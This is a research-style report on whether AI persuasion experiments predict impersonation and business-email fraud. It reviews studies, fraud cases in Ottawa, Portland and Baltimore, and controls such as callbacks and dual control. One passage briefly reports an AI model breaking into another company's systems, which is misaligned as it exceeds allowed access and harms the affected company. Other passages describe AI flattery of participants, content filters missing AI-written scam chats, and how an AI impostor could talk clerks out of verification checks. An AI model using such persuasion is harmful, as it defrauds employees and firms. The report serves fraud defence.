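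Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%, so the AI raised more than three times as much extra money. In the paper's first version, the increases were 17.2% and 6.4%, so the multiple was a little under three. The AI's lead was much clearer than the exact multiple, which isn't reliable because the canvassers' effect was so uncertain. In the first version, the 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from about zero to 12.8% of the bonus.

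It's less clear that the AI won the money by presenting many facts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best approaches for changing people's opinions of the petition, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the approaches, which included emotional appeals, getting people to plan exactly how they would act, and building up from small commitments to larger ones.

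Across the groups in each experiment, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. That result is weak by itself, because one experiment had 15 groups and the other only eight, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The failure of the factual approach is better evidence, since it appeared in a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups. It also makes sense, because facts changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters, who needed a push more than they needed further evidence.

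The donation experiment fits either explanation. Its AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which is a kind of information. But participants also rated it above the canvassers on every other technique the researchers asked about, including ones it had no instructions to use. The biggest difference was in helping them plan how to give. No one has run the experiment with an AI slowed to human speed, so we don't know whether its lead would have vanished there too.

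### What was left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, typically about ten months after their conversations in the debating experiments and about five months after those in the canvassing experiment. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

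The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If opinions kept fading at that monthly rate, only about 1% of the effect would be left after five months (0.42⁵ ≈ 0.013). The 15% figure therefore suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. But the two studies used different models and issues, and the follow-up wasn't part of the registered plan.

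People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and the AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But the first donation had already gone to the charity, so it hardly matters that the persuasion wears off when someone makes a decision once, on the spot.

### Voices, bosses and larger sums

AI outperformed the experts in typed conversations, but nobody has run the same comparison with spoken ones. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk with an AI about the merits of feminism, but didn't test a human speaker for comparison. The AI flattered and accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with any change in their opinions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*,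 Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 could change people's beliefs in spoken conversations, but their study had only 24 participants and also lacked a human comparison. A phone call would presumably remove much of AI's speed advantage, since a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say.

None of the persuaders gave orders, either. They were anonymous strangers with no power over the participants, who could end the chat after two exchanges. The closest evidence on authority comes from GPT-5's typed conversations, where people changed their minds less when its messages appealed more to credibility, for instance by mentioning what a doctor had said. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 earlier debates, so it probably isn't a fluke. But a persuader may start citing experts because the other person is resisting. Quoting a doctor is also very different from being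 the listener's boss, because a boss may not need to win the argument.

The stakes were also small. Participants who gave their whole bonus to Save the Children, a famous charity, lost £1 they hadn't expected to receive, and everyone had volunteered for a paid study. It is hard to predict from a 21-point effect on such a gift how people would respond to a request to pay $120,000 from an employer's account. They might think much harder about a large sum, or less hard because the money isn't theirs.

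The other gap in the evidence concerns existing relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI, though more persuasive than strangers, may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts. The AI in the week-long romance-scam study built some trust, but it posed as an invented person rather than someone the participants knew. None of these experiments had an AI try to persuade people while posing as someone they already trusted.

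## Would a more persuasive AI make impersonation fraud worse?

A more persuasive AI would probably make some impersonation frauds worse, but the experiments in which AI beat expert humans give little idea of how much. The AI in those experiments won by saying a lot to people who had agreed to listen. Someone posing as a chief executive often says little and relies on the employee's reluctance to ask questions. Persuasive skill should matter most when the employee hesitates or wants to check the request.

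### Many claims or a few words

The revised paper on the expert experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), describes conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes and in which the AI made about 37 checkable claims. The fake meeting at Arup, by contrast, was probably a recording, with no way to respond to questions.

| | AI in the persuasion experiments | Fake executive |
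|---|---|---|
| What the target hears | Dozens of facts and arguments | An instruction and a reason for secrecy |
| Who seems to be speaking | An anonymous stranger | Someone entitled to give orders |
| What the target decides | Whether a policy or charity deserves support | Whether to do as the boss says |

People have a reason to follow an order because of who issued it, so a fake one needs little argument. Too much argument might even make the fraud less convincing, because a chief executive who made 37 claims in favour of one payment would seem odd, and an employee could check each claim about the company against what she knows. In the experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowing more gave modest protection, but a clerk probably knows her employer's payment routines much better than most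 people know pension policy.

The donation experiment is also less relevant to fraud than its headline result suggests. AI raised over three times as much extra money as professional canvassers, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher. Much of AI's lead came from larger gifts. A clerk ordered to pay $120,000 can't usually choose to send $40,000, so the 6.0-point difference matters more in her case.

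Persuasion can also do little to raise compliance if nearly everyone who believes the impostor already obeys, as Hofling's nurses did. It could have raised compliance more in the Arizona phone trial, where only about half of those who pressed 1 for the fake payroll office went on to enter digits. No one has measured what share of people who believe a fake executive go on to obey.

### What a persuasive impostor could add

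An AI that writes like a busy executive could be more persuasive than the criminal it replaces. When researchers slowed AI to human speed, it lost its lead over elite, coached debaters and was about as persuasive as they were. It may have no advantage over them in short messages, but few criminals are that skilled. The coached debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, while random members of the public managed 4.7. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

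The week-long romance-scam study also shows that an AI can win people's trust without giving them a lot of facts. Gressel and colleagues told their AI to write informal messages of 10 to 30 words, and it still got more people to install an app than the human partners did. This is weak evidence that AI is better than people at getting compliance.

A live AI could also respond to doubts. At Ferrari, the caller hung up when the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended. A more persuasive caller wouldn't have known the title either, but might have laughed, complained about the bad line and returned to the deal. Participants in the romance study accepted similar excuses when the AI forgot their names, though an executive who is already suspicious should be harder to reassure.

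Criminals seem unsure that AI can handle resistance. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over when it is time to extract money, because that stage requires improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions. Models have improved a lot since the interviews ended in 2025, but the criminals had a strong financial reason to judge AI's abilities correctly.

To get around a check, an impostor only has to persuade an employee to make the call after the payment instead of before it, which may not require changing her mind about anything important. He might say that the chief executive is in a meeting with regulators, or that a call would break a confidentiality agreement. No published experiment appears to measure how often AI can persuade people to put off a check. The nearest evidence comes from the donation experiment, where people rated AI 12.6 points above the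 canvassers for building up from small commitments, the method the restaurant caller used. But they rated AI higher on all 14 items in the questionnaire, so they may just have been reporting that the conversation convinced them.

AI could also increase fraud by making conversations cheaper. If a gang can hold ten times as many, losses could rise tenfold even if each conversation is no more persuasive than before. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could let scams grow despite a shortage of human workers. But insiders at the scam compounds said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. AI may become worthwhile sooner for executive fraud, because people who can pass for a finance chief or a lawyer are harder to find than people who can paste messages into a chat window.

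### Two positions

According to Ashraf, the weak point is the victim's decision to act without checking, so a fake only needs to be plausible. The Arup case fits this view well, but the evidence for it is otherwise thin. Ashraf has applied the coding scheme only to Arup and acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested it. Even the Arup case is awkward to code. Ashraf labels the victim's decision time as both "compressed" and same-day, but the codebook defines these as separate categories (5 to 30 minutes and up to 24 hours). Neither covers the week over which the employee kept paying.

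One of Ashraf's four hypotheses for future research is that AI will get higher compliance in scams that last several days than scammers get in a single contact. Ashraf proposes testing this by coding at least 100 known incidents, but incident reports mostly leave out the people who refused. Even if most of the recorded long scams succeeded, a researcher wouldn't know what share of targets complied. Testing the hypothesis would require a record of every attempt.

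The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes a different position in a June 2026 note that applies the persuasion findings to business email compromise (BEC). If they do apply, companies should expect BEC losses to rise as models become more persuasive, even if voice clones stop improving.

Some of the evidence supports this view. BEC often happens in writing, the medium in which AI beat the experts. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Participants also rarely recognised false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had made things up.

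But persuasive ability may not transfer well from one subject to another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI's success in one area, such as finance, didn't predict its success in another, and it was least effective on health. A stranger discussing the pension age differs from a supposed boss ordering a payment at least as much as those areas differ from each other.

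The two positions are compatible, because an AI could use its persuasive skill to stop the victim from checking, which is the decision Ashraf wants to protect. But a company that accepts the note's reasoning would watch for more persuasive models, while one that follows Ashraf would worry even about a crude recording if staff can't safely interrupt the boss.

### A worked example

The loss formula shows how these effects combine. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a gang makes 1,000 attempts, 10% of targets believe the impostor, 30% of believers act, and controls miss 24% of the resulting payments:

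1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2 successful payments

| Situation | Believe | Act, if they believe | Controls miss | Successful payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 24% | 7.2 |
| Better fake | 40% | 30% | 24% | 28.8 |
| Better persuader | 10% | 60% | 24% | 14.4 |
| Both | 40% | 60% | 24% | 57.6 |
| Both, with stronger controls | 40% | 60% | 3% | 7.2 |

With these numbers, the better fake does more damage than the better persuader only because belief starts lower than action. Belief could rise at most tenfold from 10%, while action could rise little more than threefold from 30%. If the crude fake already convinced 90% of targets, the better persuader would be the greater danger. The two improvements multiply, producing eight times as many successful payments. Cutting the share that controls miss from 24% to 3% would exactly cancel that increase.

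Assuming that a more persuasive AI would double the share of believers who act, from 30% to 60%, may overstate its effect. AI beat the canvassers by 6 percentage points at getting people to give anything. If it added only that much here, the share would rise to 36%, and successful payments would rise 20%, from 7.2 to 8.6. We have no reason to expect the donation result to carry over exactly, but a large lead in persuasion experiments could still mean a modest rise in fraud.

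The example also assumes that the 900 targets who don't believe the impostor never pay. If a persuader got just 5% of them to pay despite their doubts, they would add 45 attempted payments to the believers' 30. If controls missed 24% of these attempts, 18 of the 75 would succeed, more than if the persuader had doubled the share of believers who act. But none of the known deepfake cases clearly shows someone paying despite disbelief, so even 5% could be far too high. An AI that answers a doubter's questions may be more likely to convince her that the impostor is real than to get her to pay while she still doubts it.

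The terms may not be independent either. People who believe only an excellent fake are probably warier than those who fell for the crude one, so a smaller share of them might act. In that case, the better fake would produce fewer than 28.8 successful payments.

### When the impostor persuades the person who checks

So far, the example has treated the controls as if nothing the impostor says can affect them. But the clerk who is supposed to make the callback is often the person the impostor has been talking to. Suppose that, with the stronger controls, she skips 1% of checks, and the checks she does make miss 2% of frauds:

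Share missed: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3%

With the better fake and the better persuader, clerks attempt 240 payments and about 7 succeed. Now suppose the AI talks them into skipping 20% of the checks:

Share missed: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 ≈ 22%

Successful payments: 240 × 0.216 ≈ 52

The company hasn't changed its procedure, and every check its staff carry out works as well as before, but persuasion has still removed most of the protection. It has now raised two terms in the formula, the share of believers who act (from 30% to 60%) and the share of payments that the stronger controls miss (from 3% to about 22%).

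Having someone outside the conversation do the check would prevent this. Suppose the payment system automatically sends every request involving a new account to a colleague, who calls the supposed sender on a number already on file. The colleague never hears the claim that the payment is too urgent or secret to check, so the AI can't talk her out of calling. If she also skips only 1% of checks, about 7 payments succeed, however persuasive the AI was with the clerk.

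That protection fails if the colleague only asks the deceived clerk for confirmation. The impostor may also contact the colleague directly, as the criminals did at Fideuram. If the AI reached the colleague in half the cases and persuaded her as often as it persuaded the clerk, about 29 payments would succeed. Ashraf recommends two approvers partly because deceiving two people at once takes an attacker a lot of effort, but AI could reduce that effort.

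### Attitudes or payments?

Testing whether an AI can change someone's opinion of a policy is a poor way to predict whether it can get an employee to pay a fake boss. A risk assessment for fraud should measure what people do when they are wrong about who is asking, and whether they try to check. An AI could cause losses by preventing those checks, even if its arguments never improved.

Google DeepMind's tests partly address this question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in both belief and behaviour in public policy, finance and health, and gives some decisions real stakes. It also distinguishes how well manipulation works from how often a model attempts it, both with and without instructions to manipulate. How well it works matters more for fraud, because a criminal will supply the instructions. King cautions that behaviour in these controlled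 studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, and says the team plans to study audio, video and AI agents next. Audio and video are central to the frauds that worry companies most.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measures outcomes much closer to fraud, counting the actions targets take and the money they lose instead of judging what they write. But its targets are AI agents, so we can't use the results to estimate how often an employee would pay. They would be more relevant to a company that lets an AI agent make payments.

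A better test would put payment staff in a simulated office, where a supposed manager orders a transfer. Some would get a short scripted order, some would talk to a human impostor who could answer questions, and others would talk to an AI impostor. All the impostors would claim the same rank, and half the participants would work under a rule that a second person must check new accounts. The researchers would record whether participants believed the manager was genuine, whether they tried to verify the order and whether the transfer went through. Comparing the scripted order with the two live impostors would show how much conversation helps the fraud, and comparing the human and AI impostors would show how much AI adds.

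Even a small test of this kind could detect a large effect. If everyone believed the manager, about 42 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in payments from 30% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36% would take about 960 per group. A small trial could therefore provide strong evidence against the more alarming forecasts, even if it couldn't show that persuasion had no effect.

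### How developers treat persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of the most serious risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and biological and other weapons. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post that criticises persuasion's later removal, the highest threshold was for content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. Fraud also depends on getting people to act, so this threshold was more relevant to it than a measure of opinion would have been.

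OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and says that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria. BEC falls far below that threshold, since even $200 billion, the low end of that range, would be more than 60 times the BEC losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

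The framework still includes some social engineering, the manipulation of people to get access or money, under "long-range autonomy", a category for further research. This category includes a model's ability to deceive people when a long operation requires it. That covers an AI that runs a serious attack by itself, but not a criminal who uses an AI to imitate a finance chief.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the removal a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to test before release. The later experiments weaken the point about testing somewhat, because researchers did measure persuasion, but they needed thousands of participants and didn't measure fraud.

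Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, calling its approach "exploratory". Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, a threshold about 40 times Arup's loss.

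OpenAI is now revising its main safety framework, though for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after one of its models broke into another company's systems and a forthcoming model, Astra, neared the highest cybersecurity threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still judged the model by the existing framework.

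Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

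Google's definition is more relevant to fraud because it includes behaviour, but it also requires severe harm, which probably excludes most impersonation. The April version added lower thresholds for some risks, to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for manipulation, although Google says it may add others. A lower threshold for manipulation would be the natural way to cover fraud that costs companies millions of dollars at a time.

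Even a lower threshold would miss some deepfake fraud, because it would measure how well a model manipulates people in conversation. A recording like the one at Arup needs only a convincing face and voice and a short script. A company could therefore make this kind of fraud easier by releasing a voice-cloning tool with no persuasive ability.

OpenAI prefers to deal with many manipulation risks by monitoring its products after release. Monitoring makes sense for political campaigns that produce thousands of similar messages, but it may work less well for a fake executive. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely available content filters, including OpenAI's, and the filters flagged none of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless on their own. A request to pay a supplier before the weekend looks harmless too. A filter that reads one conversation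 at a time would miss that a user is writing as the chief executives of 40 companies, but investigators who can see the account's whole history might notice.

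## How do callbacks and dual control stop a fraudulent payment, and how do they fail?

Callbacks and dual control add a channel or a person that the fraudster doesn't control. They fail when the fraudster supplies the phone number, or when the second person accepts what the first believes without checking it. Some of the best evidence comes from American and Canadian cities, because auditors and public records requests expose details that companies usually keep private. None of the city cases involved a reported deepfake, but a callback works the same way whether the request comes by email or in a cloned voice.

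### Making the call

A fact about the payment, such as a new payee or a changed account number, should trigger the callback. If a clerk calls back only when a request feels wrong, the company depends on her spotting fakes, which most people do badly. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends using a second channel to verify changes in account information. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* recommends double-checking every payment request, including a one-time payment for a company leader.

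A callback must use a phone number that the company had before the request arrived. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes an accounts payable employee who got an email about a supplier's new bank account. Because he was busy that day, he called the number in the email to confirm, and the next day his team sent $620,000. J.P. Morgan warns in its advice on callbacks that criminals also create fake websites and search results, so a number on file is safer than one from a search engine.

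The company also has to place the call itself, because a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox may expect a callback and phone first. In January 2021, a hacker posing as a supplier to the city of Baltimore asked the city to move the supplier's payments to a third bank, and someone claiming to be the supplier's finance chief phoned the city's finance department to discuss the change. Two days later the city sent $376,213, according to CBS News, even though a receiving bank had already returned an earlier transfer as fraudulent.

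A video meeting set up by the supposed executive isn't a callback either, as the Arup case showed. A personal question, like the one asked at Ferrari, may expose an impostor, but it keeps the employee in a conversation the impostor started.

Once the right person answers, asking whether the supplier has changed banks and, if so, what the new account number is, is safer than reading out the number and waiting for a yes. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Ampel, 2026), a teaching case about a fictional company, a finance officer asks a deepfake of her boss whether a payment is for the joint venture they discussed last month. The deepfake says yes, and her doubts disappear.

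The caller then writes down the number they dialled, where they found it, who answered and what that person confirmed. Someone else reads this record before releasing the money. The caller should be a colleague who has had no contact with the sender, so that the sender has had no chance to talk them out of calling.

### What the second person sees

The online payment system described in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, is a simple example of dual control. After one employee enters a payment, a second employee must log in with her own username and password and approve it before the software sends the order to the bank.

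Dual control protects well against a stolen password. A thief who logs in as one employee still needs a second set of credentials, and the waiting payment may alert staff because nobody at the company entered it. The protection is much weaker when an impostor has deceived an employee into entering the payment, because she will confirm that she entered it if anyone asks, and it looks like any other item in the queue.

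The approver therefore needs evidence that didn't come from the preparer, such as the supplier's contract, the bank details already in the system and a colleague's record of the callback. *Tips for Originators to Comply with the 2026 Risk Management Rules* (Bennett, 2025) says that a fraudster may get past one individual but "will have difficulty tricking two". But tricking one employee may be enough if that employee passes the request on in good faith. The Tallahassee Inspector General's *Payment Diversion* (2020) describes a city employee who believed an email from a fake supplier and asked the finance department to change the supplier's bank details. The department made the change because a colleague had asked for it, and the city's next payments went to the fraudster.

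### A supplier changes its bank details

In April 2022, the housing bureau of Portland, Oregon, was about to wire $1.4 million to a nonprofit building affordable housing for the city. The city treasurer noticed that the name on the receiving account didn't match the nonprofit's. According to *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach* (Ellis, 2022), the treasurer wanted to be certain that the bureau "had spoken to someone known to them" at the nonprofit. Two officials told her the details were correct, and she released the money.

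The officials had received their confirmation from the impostor. Emails show that one of them was in contact that day with a supposed treasury manager whose messages carried the nonprofit's logo. Three people had considered the payment, but all three seem to have relied on the word of the same criminal.

The treasurer asked the right question but accepted an incomplete answer. If she had also asked whom the officials had called, and on what number, they would probably have realised that they hadn't spoken to anyone they knew. Better still, someone in her own office could have phoned the nonprofit, whose number the city would have had on file from the $17 million contract they had signed a year earlier. The nonprofit's staff would have said that they hadn't changed banks.

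She also asked the officials to check later that day that the money had arrived. Nobody at the nonprofit confirmed that it had, and the city discovered the fraud only after a second attempt in May. By then the money was gone, and the city had to pay the nonprofit again. A missing confirmation should prompt an immediate call to the bank.

### An executive wants a confidential transfer

*Investigation into the Transfer of Funds to a Fraudulent Supplier* (2019), by Ottawa's Office of the Auditor General, describes a fake executive's order almost minute by minute. At 10:29 on a Friday morning in July 2018, the city treasurer got an email that appeared to come from the city manager, the city's top administrator, asking whether she was at her desk. "Yes, call me," she replied. Instead of calling, the fraudster emailed to request a deposit of US$97,797 for an acquisition and told her not to discuss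 it with anybody in the office.

She looked up the company due to receive the money, found an American web design firm and assumed the deal concerned the city's website. The bank details arrived at 12:11. Treasury staff created the transfer at 12:35 and released it at 12:43.

Two people probably handled the payment, since the investigators checked two years of transfers and found none that the same person had both created and released. But the treasury staff had only the treasurer's approval and the fraudster's email with the bank details. They had no contract, invoice or budget code. The investigators also found that any of five employees, working alone, could have created and released a transfer of up to $25 million. Staff had believed the banking system prevented this until the investigators asked them to test it.

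At 12:50 the treasurer wrote to the city manager's real address that the payment had gone through. He made a note to ask her about it later. If she had written half an hour earlier to ask whether he wanted the transfer, he could have stopped it. She discovered the fraud five days later, when the fraudster asked for another US$154,238 while she was in a council meeting with the real city manager, and she asked him about it in person.

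An earlier attempt had failed that spring. An email in the name of the public library's chief executive asked for a transfer but left out the bank details. The deputy treasurer emailed the real chief executive, apparently only to get the missing details, and learned that she had never asked for any money. The investigators don't report that anyone was suspicious. A rule requiring this kind of query for every new payee would probably have stopped the July fraud too.

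Under a sound procedure, someone in accounts payable would have received the treasurer's request and checked it by calling the city manager's office on the number in the staff directory. Calling the treasurer back would not have exposed the fraud, because the treasurer had been deceived.

### How much does independence matter?

Suppose that each approver misses 20% of frauds. If the two judge independently, the share that gets past both is:

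0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

Now suppose that half the time the second approver simply copies the first:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12%

A single approver would miss 20% of fraudulent payments, so copying half the time removes half the benefit of a second approver. Adding a third who also copies half the time would lower the miss rate only to about 7%. The company would do better to keep two approvers and make sure the second one really checks.

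Two approvers can also fail together without copying each other. Suppose that one fraud in ten comes with forged documents so good that anyone who relies on them will be fooled, and that each approver misses 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall. But together they miss:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 11%

That is nearly as bad as if the second approver copied the first half the time, even though both made their own judgments. Reading the documents more carefully wouldn't help with the excellent forgeries, but a phone call to the supplier would, because it gives the second approver different evidence.

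The Eighth Circuit was more optimistic about requiring two employees, reasoning that only one in every few thousand recipients of a malicious email clicks on an infected link, so two people at the same company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. In Ottawa's phishing test in January 2018, 53 of 200 employees clicked. At that rate, two particular employees would both click about 7% of the time, even if they decided independently. A test email that gets past the spam filters may draw more clicks than most real phishing emails, but the court's figure looks far too low for a targeted attack.

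### Four other ways the checks fail

These controls can fail when senior people are allowed to override them. Ottawa's treasurer told investigators that the city manager could override the payments policy in an urgent situation. She had some basis for this, because a by-law allowed the city manager to take unusual action in emergencies and report it afterwards. The real city manager also thought he had some authority to request urgent payments, subject to several conditions. Neither he nor his predecessor had ever directly asked staff to make one, so the exception was of little use to them, but it made the impostor's order seem legitimate. Ottawa's Office of the Auditor General recommended telling all managers that they may not override controls.

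Thresholds are another weakness. Ottawa required a second approver, in addition to the person who created the transfer, only above $25 million. The fraudulent transfer was about half of one percent of that. Criminals can stay under a lower threshold by splitting the money into smaller payments. A company that calls back only for payments above $50,000 may lose $135,000 in three transfers of $45,000. It can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total it sends a payee over a month, and by calling about every new account, however small the first payment.

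Callbacks are also less reliable when criminals have broken into the supplier's systems. In a scenario from J.P. Morgan, an employee correctly phones the supplier's accounting department to confirm a change to the supplier's payment details. The department emails its finance chief to check, but a criminal controls the finance chief's mailbox and approves the change. The employee needed to speak directly to the person responsible for the change.

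Bennett suggests that if a supplier phones about new bank details, the company can check by phone or email, using contact details from its own records. Email is a poor choice because a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox could make the call and then answer the emailed check. Criminals can also prepare for a phone check by asking the company to update the supplier's phone number weeks before they mention a new account. A company should confirm a new phone number by calling the old one.

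Ottawa later lost $558,000 to fraud, which the city blamed on an illegal act against a partner agency (CTV News, *City of Ottawa makes $558,000 fraudulent transaction, treasurer says*). Tighter rules inside one organisation don't secure the email accounts of the organisations it pays.

Finally, staff may stop using a control, or it may never have been written down. Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025) describes another fraud against that city, in which employees changed a supplier's bank details for an impostor. The inspector general found that staff weren't using controls that the city had set up after investigations in 2019 and 2022. In Fresno, California, staff skipped two unwritten procedures, according to a grand jury report covered by Fresnoland (2024). They didn't authenticate the form with the new bank details, and no second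 employee reviewed the large payments. Government Technology reports that the city lost about $600,000 and now phones suppliers on a number already on file.

### Nobody has to challenge the boss

If the compliance reading is right, many employees will hesitate to call back because doing so seems like accusing the boss of fraud. A fixed rule that the treasury calls about every new account removes most of that awkwardness, because a call to the chief executive's office then doesn't suggest that anyone distrusts the chief executive. A clerk under pressure can truthfully say that she has no way to release the money until a colleague has made the call.

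The rule also helps if the deception reading is right, because someone checks even when the clerk suspects nothing. So a finance manager can adopt it without deciding which reading is correct.

Executives could easily undermine these controls, much as doctors undermined the rule against telephone orders in Hofling's study. If a chief executive complains about callbacks, or gets one waived as a favour, staff will learn that the rule is optional. Helt's *Deepfake Fraud* recommends running realistic simulations of such frauds to see whether staff follow the procedures, and checking whether a request can bypass controls just because it seems to come from a senior leader or is marked confidential. It also recommends training employees to verify requests rather than to spot deepfakes, and explaining that the procedures protect them as well as the company.

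### Delay, cost and shared passwords

The main objection to these checks is that they slow down thousands of honest payments to catch a few fraudulent ones. Nacha (2026) quotes the head of a company that sells supplier-management software, who says that a business with 10,000 suppliers can expect half of them to change their information in a year. If each change led to a ten-minute call, the calls would take about 830 hours a year, a little under half of one full-time job, and cost about $33,000 at $40 an hour. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of $123,000, the average in BEC complaints to the FBI, about every three and a half years.

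That estimate leaves out unanswered calls and late payments but includes suppliers who changed only an address. The greater danger may be that busy staff bypass the checks.

Choice Escrow, a small Missouri company that held money for people buying property, turned down dual control when it opened its online account, and also declined a daily limit on transfers. In November 2009, one of its managers read about a phishing scam and asked the bank whether it could block transfers abroad. The bank said it couldn't and again recommended dual control. The manager declined because a colleague was often alone in the office, so dual control "would be really tough unless we all shared pass words". Shared passwords would have let one person approve her own payments, which dual control is meant to prevent.

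Four months later, a thief used a virus to steal an employee's login details and sent $440,000 from the company's account to Cyprus. The Eighth Circuit ruled that Choice had to bear the loss. Under the applicable law, a bank normally pays for a fraudulent order, but the customer pays if it refused a reasonable security procedure in writing and the bank then followed the agreed procedure in good faith.

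The court wasn't persuaded by Choice's argument that dual control would delay payments. The colleague who was often alone wasn't authorised to send payments. One employee could have entered a transfer in the morning and another could have approved it in the afternoon. Choice generally knew the dates of property sales in advance, and it could have authorised more people. These are good answers for an escrow company, but a firm with one bookkeeper and urgent bills would find dual control harder. The owner could approve payments remotely, but would need to see more than the bookkeeper's summary.

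The case involved a stolen login rather than a deceived employee. If a deceived clerk who is authorised to make payments sends the money herself, the company is probably in an even weaker position, because under the same law a customer also bears the loss on an order it authorised.

Nacha sets the rules for the ACH network, which American companies use for payroll and many supplier payments. Since June 2026, it has required every business that sends ACH payments to have procedures for identifying suspected fraud, but this doesn't change who bears the loss. The requirement covers payments made under "false pretenses", such as when someone lies about their identity, their authority to act for another person or who owns the receiving account, so it includes both fake executives and fake suppliers. But Nacha doesn't require callbacks, dual control or any check for fraud before a payment goes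 through. Its rules also don't cover wire transfers, which the criminals used in Ottawa, Portland and the Choice Escrow case.

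## Which measures have been shown to reduce losses?

There is little good evidence that any measure reduces losses, and the best-tested one, phishing training, does very little. A callback would have stopped most of the frauds described so far, but nobody appears to have published a controlled test of callbacks. Payee name checks and the UK's reimbursement rule are better studied than callbacks but less well than training, since British fraud figures show roughly what happened as banks introduced them. A measure with weak evidence may still work well, and a company that adopted only well-tested measures would be poorly protected.

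### Training people to spot a fake

The best evidence on training comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Ho, Mirian and colleagues randomly assigned about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system to several kinds of training or to none, and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees in the training groups saw a lesson whenever they fell for an email. On average, their failure rate was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained colleagues.

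The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Three-quarters of staff spent a minute or less on the lesson page. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, which could be because better lessons work or because careful people are more likely to finish them.

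In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after clicking a link in a simulated phishing email became, if anything, more likely to fall for later ones. Perhaps the page reassured them that the company was looking after their security.

The same study found that employees were more useful for reporting suspicious emails. They had a button for this and kept using it throughout the study, often within minutes of an email's arrival, so the company could warn everyone else or delete the message. This helps most when criminals write to many people at once, but it could also help against a fake executive. Arup's employee suspected phishing before he joined the video meeting, and the fraud might have ended there if he had been in the habit of reporting suspicious messages.

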